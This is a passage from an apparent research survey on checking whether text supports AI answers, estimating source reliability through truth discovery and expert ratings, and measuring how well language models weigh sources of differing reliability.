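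An average near 80% also leaves many errors of both kinds. GauntletScore accepted 82% of supported claims and rejected 77% of unsupported ones. If it performed equally well on the English answers from 2008, it would accept about 65 of the 79 good answers and 214 of the 940 bad ones, so only 23% of the answers it accepted would be good. That is three times the precision of accepting every answer, but still too low to rely on.

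Checking a whole answer appears to be harder. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark gives a language model a document and a request, and asks for a long answer based only on the document. Google DeepMind (2024) divided the examples into a public set of 860 and a private set of 859. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, in which two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the answers. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The judges also fail evasive answers, such as saying that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. In December 2025 the highest score was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

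Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 answers with human ratings. Their published rates imply that 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 were not. GPT-5 correctly failed 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but also failed 69 grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly failed 33 and wrongly failed 42. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with the human raters more often than either model did, though it would have missed all 68 ungrounded answers. With judges this unreliable, a model's score on the benchmark is only a rough estimate of how often its answers are grounded.

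A checker's average score is also a poor guide to how it will do on new material. Ding and colleagues found that one widely used entailment model had an AUROC of 0.90 on short factual claims and 0.53, close to chance, on long-form answers. BERTScore, a simpler measure of similarity in meaning, reached 0.91 on the long answers and 0.69 on the short ones. MiniCheck was steadier, with 0.85 and 0.88. A prompted model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on four data sets but failed to return a usable score for 15% of the items. Subject matter also makes a difference. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck was right about 69% of claims in a financial test, and further training on financial examples raised this to 76%. Ding and colleagues recommend choosing a checker by testing it on a labelled sample of the material it will handle, which seems right given how widely these results vary.

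### Hard cases

Suppose an answer about George Harrison's age adds that the album sold well. The paragraph with his date of birth supports the age but doesn't mention sales. If everything in an answer must be supported, the whole answer fails, even though its main point is sound. Checkers often make the opposite mistake and pass a long text with one bad detail. When one of GauntletScore's decision models checked each news summary in LLM-AggreFact as a whole, it caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones. The full system caught 33, largely because it also checked each sentence separately.

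A single changed word or number can reverse a verdict even when nearly all the wording still matches. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. When GauntletScore included a rule that automatically compared numbers, the rule wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. One difficulty for any such rule is that a correct number, like Harrison's age, may not appear in the text.

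Dropped qualifications are harder to define. One document in FACTS Grounding is a study from a French hospital on the correlation between being a mother aged 40 or over and having complications in pregnancy. An answer that said "pregnancy after 40 causes complications" would turn a correlation at one hospital into a general causal claim. Rashkin and colleagues would fail it for missing important context. But every summary leaves something out, and a checker can be too strict about omissions. On the Wikipedia citations, GauntletScore accepted only 71% of supported claims, while one of its own models working alone accepted 88%. Many of the errors in a sample came from rejecting a fair paraphrase or insisting on a trivial detail. The instruction to look for "materially important" omissions leaves the checker to decide what is important.

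Some answers have support only when the reader combines several sentences. In an example from Joren and colleagues, a text says that Bob's mother is Alice and, elsewhere, that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Together these sentences show that Bob was born in New York, whereas a statement that his mother was born there would not. A checker that reads a long document in pieces could miss this support, because neither sentence is enough alone. Two sentences in a summary can also each have support but be misleading together, for instance if they put events in the wrong order, so Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries.

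A text may also contain too little information to answer the question. We cannot tell from "Ali lives in Paris" which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If we also read that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the country is almost certainly France. Joren and colleagues say that a text gives "sufficient context" if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. Unlike support, sufficiency depends only on the question and the text, so a system can check it before it has an answer. A text that supports an answer is always sufficient, but a sufficient text may support a different answer from the one being checked. A biography that records Offenbach's French citizenship would be sufficient for the question about his nationality but would not support the answer "Germany".

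Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of question and text by hand to test whether models could recognise sufficient context. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. An entailment model matched 83%, even though it also received the correct answer, and simply searching the text for the correct answer matched 81%. Both models are now old, and 115 pairs is a small test, but the gap between them makes sense because an entailment model checks for one particular answer and will miss a text that clearly gives another.

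### How far people agree

People disagree about support too. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of trained annotators agreed on 88% to 92% of answers, depending on the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.69 and 0.79. Annotators agreed less with experts, matching their consensus on 86% of news summaries and 78% of conversational answers, with alphas of 0.61 and 0.54. These averages include many easy cases, so agreement on the hard ones is presumably worse. Raters in *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection* (2024) also disagreed on a looser question, whether a passage is relevant to a question. All three raters gave the same judgment on 351 of 500 pairs.

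If trained people match experts about 80% of the time, a checker with a balanced accuracy of 80% may be closer to the best achievable score than it seems, though the two measures are not directly comparable.

Agreement among models can be a misleading substitute for human labels. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label the same 160 items. The two models agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.83 (another measure corrected for chance), but only moderately with the human labels, at about 0.47. The models may make the same mistakes, or they may apply a consistent standard that differs from the annotators'. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* found no statistically significant difference among eight models at judging factual support, but its labels came from a panel of six models, so it mostly measured agreement among models. *Evaluating and Guarding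 Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a majority vote has the same problem. Each checker applies its own threshold for how much evidence is enough, and averaging their verdicts does not show which threshold is right, so someone still has to label some cases by hand.

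## How can a source's reliability be estimated when the truth is unknown?

A grounding checker estimates s, the probability that a text supports an answer, but not r, the probability that a supported answer is correct, which depends mostly on the source. If we had a list of true answers, we could count how many of a source's claims are right, but for most questions no such list exists. Truth discovery methods instead compare the claims of many sources. They assume that a source is reliable if its claims are true, and that a claim is likely to be true if reliable sources make it. This is circular, so the methods start with a guess about each source's reliability, use it to score the claims, use the scores to revise the guess, and repeat until the scores barely change.

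TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, is an influential early example. In its simplest form it has two rules:

score of a claim = 1 − Π (1 − reliability of source), over all sources that make the claim

reliability of a source = average score of its claims

The first rule gives the probability that at least one of the sources is right, if their errors are independent. Suppose three websites give birth years for four composers.

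| Composer | Site X | Site Y | Site Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenbach | 1819 | 1819 | 1821 |
| Brahms | 1833 | 1833 | 1833 |
| Bizet | 1838 | 1838 | 1836 |
| Gounod | 1818 | – | 1813 |

Every site starts with a reliability of 0.5. In the first round, a year from only one site scores 0.5, a year from two sites scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the year from all three scores 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Averaging each site's scores gives reliabilities of 0.72 for X, 0.79 for Y and 0.59 for Z. The two years for Gounod, 1818 and 1813, are tied at 0.5. In the second round, X's better record on the other composers breaks the tie, and 1818 scores 0.72 against 0.59 for 1813. The reliabilities rise to 0.89 for X, 0.95 for Y and 0.69 for Z. Y finishes ahead of X only because it skipped the disputed question.

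The wrong year, 1813, also gained in the second round. If we kept applying the two rules, every score would approach 1, because a claim's score doesn't fall when other sources contradict it. TruthFinder's full version limits this with a damping factor and lets conflicting claims lower each other's scores. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) instead gives the possible answers probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others. Each answer's weight is the product of nA/(1 − A) over the sources that give it, where A is a source's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong answers. An answer that no source gives has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the answer's probability. With the reliabilities from the first round and n = 10, 1818 has a probability of about 0.5 and 1813 about 0.3, and the rest goes to years that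 neither site gives.

In 1979, before the web existed, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a similar method for cases where doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the patients' true condition. Each doctor has a table of error rates, showing how often the doctor reaches each verdict for each true condition. The method alternates between estimating the patients' conditions from the tables and re-estimating the tables from the conditions. A table holds more information than a single reliability score. For example, if a doctor often calls healthy patients ill but never calls ill patients healthy, a verdict of "healthy" from that doctor is strong evidence. But filling in a table takes many verdicts from each observer and a short, fixed list of possible answers, so the method suits doctors better than websites that give birth years.

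### Errors in the source and errors in reading it

A website can appear unreliable because a program has misread it. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem at Google, where 16 programs called extractors collected facts such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA" from web pages. The extractors introduced far more errors than the pages contained.

In one of their examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two wrongly give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extractors process the pages and together produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya", so counting every reading as a vote gives a tie. But three of the extractors mostly agree, which suggests that the other two produced many of the "Kenya" readings by mistake.

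Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates separately whether a page states a value and whether the value is true. Each extractor has a probability R of reporting a value that the page states and a probability Q of reporting a value that the page doesn't state. At the starting values of R = 0.8 and Q = 0.2, each extractor that reports a value multiplies the odds that the page states it by 4, and each extractor that doesn't report it divides them by 4. On the first page, four extractors report "USA" and one reports "Kenya". The odds that the page states "USA" rise by a factor of 4⁴/4 = 64, and the odds that it states "Kenya" fall by the same factor. In the formula for the probability that an answer is correct, the estimated probability that the page states the value corresponds to s, and the page's accuracy corresponds to r.

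Dong and colleagues applied the model to 2.8 billion extracted facts and tested it against Freebase, a public database. They measured how well it ranked true facts above false ones by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. When the sources' starting accuracies came from Freebase, separating the two kinds of error raised the area from 0.630 to 0.693. When all sources started with the same accuracy, separating them lowered it from 0.454 to 0.439. Starting from known facts helped much more than separating the errors, but part of the gain from known facts may be circular, because the same Freebase labels appear to have supplied both the starting accuracies and the test.

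They also checked 100 randomly chosen websites with ratings above 0.9 by hand, and judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films, for instance, can earn a high rating by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of importance based on links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

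### Free text and indirect evidence

Unlike a birth year, a written answer can be partly right. *TextTruth* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "What are the symptoms of flu?" A full answer has six parts: fever, chills, cough, nasal symptoms, aches and fatigue. A method that compares whole answers might count "cough and chills" as entirely wrong and lower its writer's rating. It might also treat "tired" and "exhausted" as two different answers.

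TextTruth groups keywords with similar meanings from all the answers into "factors". It then estimates which factors are true and how reliable each user is. Reliability has two components, the share of true factors that the user mentions and the share of false ones. The user who wrote "cough and chills" mentioned two of the six true factors and no false ones, so the answer is incomplete but accurate. An answer's score is the number of its keywords that belong to true factors.

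On about 11,000 questions from two computing forums, TextTruth's choice of best answer agreed with the users' votes about 40% of the time, against 25% for the best of six other methods. Votes are only a majority opinion, so this is weak evidence that the chosen answers were true. TextTruth also did best on exam answers from 30 computer science students, which human graders had marked. But its score subtracts nothing for false factors, so a long answer with several errors can rank above a short answer with none.

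Many sources never state the claim being checked, but publish articles from which readers draw their own conclusions. *Evidence-based Trustworthiness* (Zhang, Ives and Roth, 2019) gives the example of a claim that the newsreader Tom Brokaw wants a colleague, Brian Williams, fired. One website endorses the claim directly, while another carries an article saying that Brokaw "reportedly" wants this. A program has to decide whether the article supports the claim, and it may get this wrong.

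The model gives each source a probability of making true claims. For articles, it multiplies the probability that the source offers true evidence by the probability that the program judged that evidence correctly. The second probability depends on the program's own score and on how much wording and how many names the article shares with the claim. An article that the program has probably misread therefore has little effect on the source's rating.

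Zhang, Ives and Roth tested the model on artificial sources of known accuracy and on 201 real rumours that journalists had investigated, with 589 sources. They report that it did significantly better than simpler methods on both. But they first had to give the entailment program extra training, because a majority vote over its original verdicts was correct for fewer than 40% of the claims. Today's grounding checkers are better, but their balanced accuracy is about 80%, so allowing for their errors still matters.

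### Independent sources and copies

Agreement among sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and each source is right 80% of the time. A source is four times as likely to answer "yes" when that is correct as when it is wrong, so each independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 4. Three of them bring the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of the three sources copied the other, they add no information, and the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

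Copied errors do spread widely. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because accurate sources agree anyway and there are usually many ways to be wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use Bayes' rule to weigh this evidence. Suppose sources err 20% of the time, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its data. Two sources both give the true answer to a question with probability 0.64 if they are independent and 0.768 if one copies the other, so each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. They give the same false answer with probability 0.0004 if independent and about 0.16 if one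 copies the other, so each shared false answer multiplies the odds by 400, while each disagreement divides them by 5.

To use this test, a program has to know which answers are false, but it can judge that properly only after discounting the copies. The method therefore alternates between detecting copies and judging answers. In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Another is wrong about three, and two more have copied it, one of them adding an error. A majority vote gets three employers wrong, and TruthFinder accepts everything in the copied source. The copy-detecting method at first also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between two independent sources, because they agree about three researchers. This falls to 0.18 once the method judges the shared answers to be true. It gets four of the five employers right after discounting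 the copies, and all five when it also weights sources by their accuracy. Its final estimates of accuracy are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

A program can also give less weight to sources that might be copies. If there is a 40% chance of copying between any two of three sources, and copiers copy 80% of their data, the three count as about 2.1 independent votes. In the yes-or-no example, this lowers the probability from 98.5% to about 95%.

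A larger test used author lists from 877 online bookshops for 1,263 computer science books. The bookshops gave an average of four different author lists per book. The correct answers, for 100 randomly chosen books, came from their covers.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Copy detection | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with credit for similar author lists | 89% |
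| TruthFinder | 83% |

The estimates of source accuracy matter as much for a trust rating. The 46 bookshops with enough books in the test had an average accuracy of 54%. The best version of the copy-detecting method estimated 61%, while TruthFinder, without its adjustment for similar answers, estimated 91%. Being copied did not indicate quality either, since a majority vote among only the ten most copied bookshops got 58% of the lists right.

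Weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copies can give worse results than a plain vote, as it did in simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers. A source that many others copy appears to be confirmed by them, so its rating rises and its errors count for more.

The exact ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. *From Appearance to Essence*, a 2017 comparison of twelve truth discovery methods, found that knowing the true answers to only a few of the questions can bias such comparisons. The bookshop test had true answers for 100 of its 1,263 books. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues write that no single method works best everywhere.

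### Ratings by human experts

Human experts can use evidence that truth discovery ignores, such as who owns a website, how it makes money and how many fact-checks it has failed. NewsGuard's commercial product, *News Reliability Ratings*, scores more than 35,000 sources from 0 to 100. The company says the publishers it rates account for over 95% of online engagement with news.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) reports mostly strong correlations among six sets of expert ratings of news sites. The researchers filled in missing ratings statistically and combined the sets into one score for each of 11,520 web domains. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* follow their approach, pooling ratings of 24,000 domains in more than 100 countries.

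This agreement suggests that the ratings reflect more than personal taste, but the six raters may not be independent. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) examines two rating organisations whose criteria are similar and draw on the same principles of good journalism. Raters like these could overlook the same faults. A site that scores 80 out of 100 may also be right about far more or far less than 80% of what it reports, so anyone who wants to use the score as the probability r would first need to compare it with graded claims.

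Some experts write a background check on a source instead of giving it a number. Media Bias / Fact Check, a website run by volunteers, publishes reports on the ownership, funding, political leaning and past errors of news sources. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) collected 6,709 of these reports and tested whether language models could write similar ones. Reports written by GPT-3.5 with web search contained only 26% of the facts in the human reports. The measure was imperfect, since a human report compared with itself scored 84%, but this explains only a small part of the shortfall. Newer models would probably do better.

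Even these incomplete checks seemed to help. Eleven researchers answered questions using pairs of web pages that contradicted each other, and rated how difficult it was to decide which page to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult). The average rating was 1.95 with a background check and 2.88 without one. The researchers also preferred answers from a language model that had been given the checks. But the difficulty ratings don't measure whether people trusted the right page.

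Coverage is also limited. Media Bias / Fact Check had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in these experiments, and nine of those reports were incomplete or lacked crucial information. Language models could fill these gaps, but as Schlichtkrull acknowledges, they would be relying on web pages that may not deserve trust themselves. A report written this way can convince only readers who already trust some of its sources.

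### Differences between subjects

Suppose a website is right about 95 of 100 sports results but only 5 of 10 medical claims. Its overall accuracy is 100 out of 110, or 91%. If that figure is used to rate all its claims, the medical ones will be rated 91% even though only half of them are right.

Truth discovery can in principle rate a source separately on each subject. Knowledge-Based Trust can rate a whole website as one source, or rate its dates of birth separately from its places of birth, and can even do this for a single page. The difficulty is a lack of data. Dong and colleagues found that 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts, so their system merges small sources into larger ones, aiming for at least five facts in each. Five is still very few, since a source that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all five right and looking perfect.

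Expert scores usually apply to a whole domain, which has the same problem. Science Feedback takes 892 domains from a ranking of the world's top universities and gives every one the highest score. That seems reasonable for published research, but a university's website may also carry press releases and personal pages on any subject. Written background checks can be more specific. Some warn, for example, that a source is unreliable on health care or on news about one of its advertisers. But a program that needs a value for r must turn the warning into a number.

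### When most sources are wrong

A majority can be wrong even if no source copies another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava show that a vote among equally accurate, independent sources favours the truth as long as each source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, each source needs to be right only slightly more than one time in 11. But a common misconception concentrates the errors on one answer. If independent sources each have a 40% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority of three is right 35% of the time, and the majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. When the majority is wrong, truth discovery would also lower the ratings of the sources that were right.

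Most of these methods also assume that each question has a single true answer. Dong and colleagues give nationality as an example of such a question, but Offenbach grew up in Cologne and later became a French citizen. A page that calls him German may be describing his youth, and these methods would rate it as less reliable even though the statement is not exactly wrong.

Sources may also deceive deliberately. In one simulation with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 falsifiers could not change a single answer if they copied everything from one another. But if each copied only half its data and chose the rest at random, they looked independent, and six were enough. Four were enough if the source they copied was accurate about everything else.

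Evidence from outside the vote, such as Freebase in Knowledge-Based Trust, gives some protection. Expert ratings could also provide starting values, although experts can share a misconception too. Neither helps much with a new page on an obscure subject. When Thomas Germain invented his hot-dog championship, his blog was presumably the only source, so an algorithm had no conflicting claims to analyse. Expert raters concentrate on established publishers, so they are unlikely to have rated such a page. The best available value of r for it is the average for similar pages.

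## How well do language models weigh sources of differing reliability?

A language model that searches the web has to decide how far to revise its answer when a page contradicts what it learned in training. Bayes' rule gives a benchmark. Suppose a question has four options, and a model puts 70% on A and 10% on each of the others. A website then gives the answer as B. If the site is right with probability r, and otherwise equally likely to give any of the three wrong options, its answer should multiply the odds of B by

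3r/(1 − r)

For a site that is right 80% of the time, this factor is 12. The probability of B rises from 10% to 57%, so the model should switch to B. For a site that is right half the time, the factor is 3 and B reaches only 25%, so the model should stay with A. A site that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so the factor is 1. If a site is right less often than that, its answer is evidence against B.

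### Learn2Discern

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models take a source's reliability into account when they revise their answers. In their experiment, Learn2Discern, a model first answers a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then attribute a figure to a named news site and ask the model to answer again. The figure is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites range from obscure to popular and from unreliable to reliable, according to combined expert ratings. The researchers attribute false figures to reliable sites as often as to unreliable ones, so they can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the claim.

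Researchers set three requirements for models, and most of the 299 American chatbot users they surveyed endorsed them. A model should revise its answer more when the source is more reliable, and more when the source's figure is closer to the truth than the model's first answer. It should also keep a correct answer when a site contradicts it.

The measure for the first requirement is the rank correlation between the size of the revision and the site's reliability, which is about 0 if they are unrelated. For the second, the researchers correlate the size of the revision with the improvement on offer:

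improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claimed figure − truth|

If the true figure is 40 and the model says 50, accepting a claim of 40 gives an improvement of 10, and accepting a claim of 80 gives −30. The model isn't given the true figure, so it can do well only by recognising which figures are plausible. The third measure is the share of correct first answers that the model keeps after reading a false claim.

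Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, revisions to answers had a correlation of 0.03 with source reliability and 0.07 with popularity. Larger and newer models were better at recognising helpful claims and keeping correct answers, but no better at weighing sources.

| Model | Correlation with reliability | Correlation with improvement | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
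| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

The correlation with reliability makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Even a model that weighed sources perfectly would probably score well below 1, because the size of a revision also depends on how far the claim is from the first answer and on the question's units. A model that knows a figure is false is also right to ignore it, whoever published it. But the researchers also compared revisions for the same question and multiplier, which removes most of the differences in scale. The more reliable site produced the larger revision only 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Ties must have been common, since models left their answers unchanged in 48% of trials, but the result is still very close to chance.

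A model could fail this test because it misjudges the sites' reliability or because it doesn't act on its judgement. To separate these, the researchers had models rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and told them to revise more for reliable sites. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores, so they were partly accurate. The revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.089 with the expert scores, so both failures contribute. Models probably act on their judgement less in ordinary use, when the prompt doesn't tell them to.

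Other prompts had mixed effects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth. Describing the task as Bayesian updating made models more sensitive to reliability, but they also revised too much and gave up more correct answers.

The experiment covers only numerical questions and gives each site a single reliability score across all subjects. A user reports what the site said, and a model might reasonably distrust the user. The researchers therefore told GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini that a web search had verified the quotation, or presented it as a retrieved snippet, and the results were similar. Even so, a real search is more complex because it returns several whole pages. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, has also since been superseded.

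### Track records and declared accuracy

Some later experiments state a source's reliability in the prompt, so the model doesn't need prior knowledge of it. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two people forecast the level of a river. In a log of their forecasts, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave a new forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, taking the records at face value would give credences of 90% and 50%, a gap of 40 points. The gap was 41 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 19 for GPT-5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and on average recalled the better record as about 14 correct forecasts instead of 18, which may partly explain its smaller gap.

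Five of the six models also applied the records to natural explanations of events in the village, such as a fever caused by conditions in the goat pens. But they hardly applied the records to spiritual explanations of the same events. So these models can limit a source's credibility to certain subjects.

Small models do much worse when the prompt states a source's accuracy as a percentage. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B four-option questions with a suggestion from a predictor whose stated accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. They sampled each model's answer at least 200 times with and without the suggestion to measure how its probabilities changed. By the formula 3r/(1 − r), a suggestion from a predictor with 95% accuracy should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 57, and one from a predictor with 5% accuracy should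 divide them by about 6, so the two effects should differ by a factor of 361. They differed by a factor of about 4.3 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

Both models moved towards the suggested option even when the predictor was supposedly right 0% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, they should have ruled that option out. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the suggested option's odds by about 1.5 on average. The models moved away from an option when a professor said it was wrong, so they could use negative evidence if it was explicit. Guo and colleagues suggest that training which rewards following hints may be responsible. When they trained a small artificial model this way, it began to follow a source that gave no information. This shows the mechanism is possible, but they had no access to the real models' training.

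This weakness may be less severe in larger models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that a false claim swayed models far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was the user's own belief. Models were particularly likely to accept a claim presented as the official output of a lookup tool. This ordering is sensible, but it gives anyone who can tamper with such a tool a lot of influence.

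Weighing a source also means changing its weight when new evidence arrives. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models read a source's figure for a rate and then saw outcomes that contradicted it. A Bayesian reader would give a less reliable source less weight from the start and abandon its figure as contrary evidence accumulated. Gemma 3 12B only discounted the less reliable source, Qwen3 8B only abandoned the figure, and Llama 3.1 8B did neither.

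### Statistics that cannot be right

Sometimes a model has to judge a source by the quality of its evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models workplace message threads in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers who stay with a company. They measured the influence of one of them, here the only dissenter, with a source preference index:

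index = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's estimate − average of the others)

In one thread, an analyst gave 49% and the other three sources gave around 82%. The index is 0 if the model answers 82% and 1 if it answers 49%. If the four sources were independent and equally accurate, the best answer under Bayes' rule would be roughly their plain average, 74%, which gives an index of 0.25.

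The analyst deserves more weight if he describes a sound method, and the models did give him more. But in some versions of the thread, his statistics were impossible. He reported a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%, when a survey of 2,400 customers would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way. An impossible interval suggests a mistake or an invention, so it should add nothing to the source's influence. Across models and topics, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the index was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. An index of 0.67 gives the dissenter about six times the weight of each of the other three sources.

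When Opus reviewed the claim in isolation, it identified the impossible interval every time. In the threads, it questioned the interval in its written reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in about two thirds of those it still endorsed the source. This resembles the gap in Learn2Discern between models' ratings of news sites and their use of those ratings.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a prompt that listed the exact errors to look for. They conclude that such prompts bring blanket scepticism, because models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. That seems too strong for three of the six models:

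| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | With checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

With the checklist, three models relied less on both valid and impossible statistics, but the drop was larger for the impossible ones, so the checklist helped them tell the two apart. GPT-5.4's reliance on valid statistics hardly changed. The other three models relied on impossible statistics about as much as before, or more. In practice, nobody could write the checklist without knowing what was wrong.

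### Documents that contradict each other

An early study of conflicting web pages found that signs of quality had little influence on models' answers. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models of the time pairs of paragraphs with opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They measured how persuasive a paragraph was by how often a model's answer agreed with it. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made a paragraph substantially more persuasive. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect or made it less persuasive. The paragraphs did not include web addresses, so the models could not easily tell who had published them.

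Models do prefer some sources to others when they can see the source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) attributed conflicting information to different kinds of sources and found that models consistently preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. Two differences between the studies may explain why the source made almost no difference in Learn2Discern. Learn2Discern compared news sites, which are much harder to tell apart than a government and a social media user. Its models could also keep their first answer, whereas those in *Whose Facts Win?* chose between two attributed claims. Both studies found that models favour popular sources.

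An answer can also hide a conflict by following one document and ignoring another. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) point out that a typical grounding check misses this because it accepts a claim if any document supports it. Their method splits an answer into claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant for each claim. The first score is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. The second takes the documents that support or contradict a claim, finds the share that contradict it, and averages that share over the claims. If four of six claims have both supporting and contradicting documents, the first score is 0.67, even if all six have support.

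Liu and colleagues asked three models for short reports on 100 contested topics. About half the claims in the reports had evidence both for and against them. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements barely helped. For GPT-5.4 mini, they reduced the share of contested claims from 51% to 50%. The scoring method may partly explain this, since a report that says "A found this, but B found that" can count as two contested claims.

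Telling a model where its documents disagreed was more useful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing the conflicts. Among the 221 questions where the method found a conflict, the revisions corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones. Other revisions also introduced errors, including one about chewing gum in Singapore. The test's answer is that only importing and selling gum are illegal, but several official-looking documents stated that chewing it is illegal, so a model switched to that answer.

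Liu and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-20b would answer more accurately if it assessed how trustworthy each document was. Conflict feedback had already raised its accuracy from 82.60% to 85.03%. Adding the trustworthiness assessment raised it only to 85.19%, a gain of one or two answers on a test of about 800 questions. This was a small preliminary experiment on one model, but the result fits the evidence that models make poor use of their own judgements about sources.

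### Which sources AI answers cite

A model also weighs sources when it chooses which pages to cite, and the evidence on how well it does this conflicts. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 queries. A language model, guided by examples that two graduate students had graded, scored each page on eight criteria, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, authorship and layout. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100. Google's ordinary search came seventh with 79.9, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro came tenth with 78.5.

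Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They asked four assistants about 100 false or disputed claims on subjects such as health and the war in Ukraine, then looked up the cited websites in Media Bias / Fact Check and other lists. Of the sources with a rating, 86% of Perplexity's were credible, compared with 71% of GPT-5's, the lowest share of the four. However, only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility.

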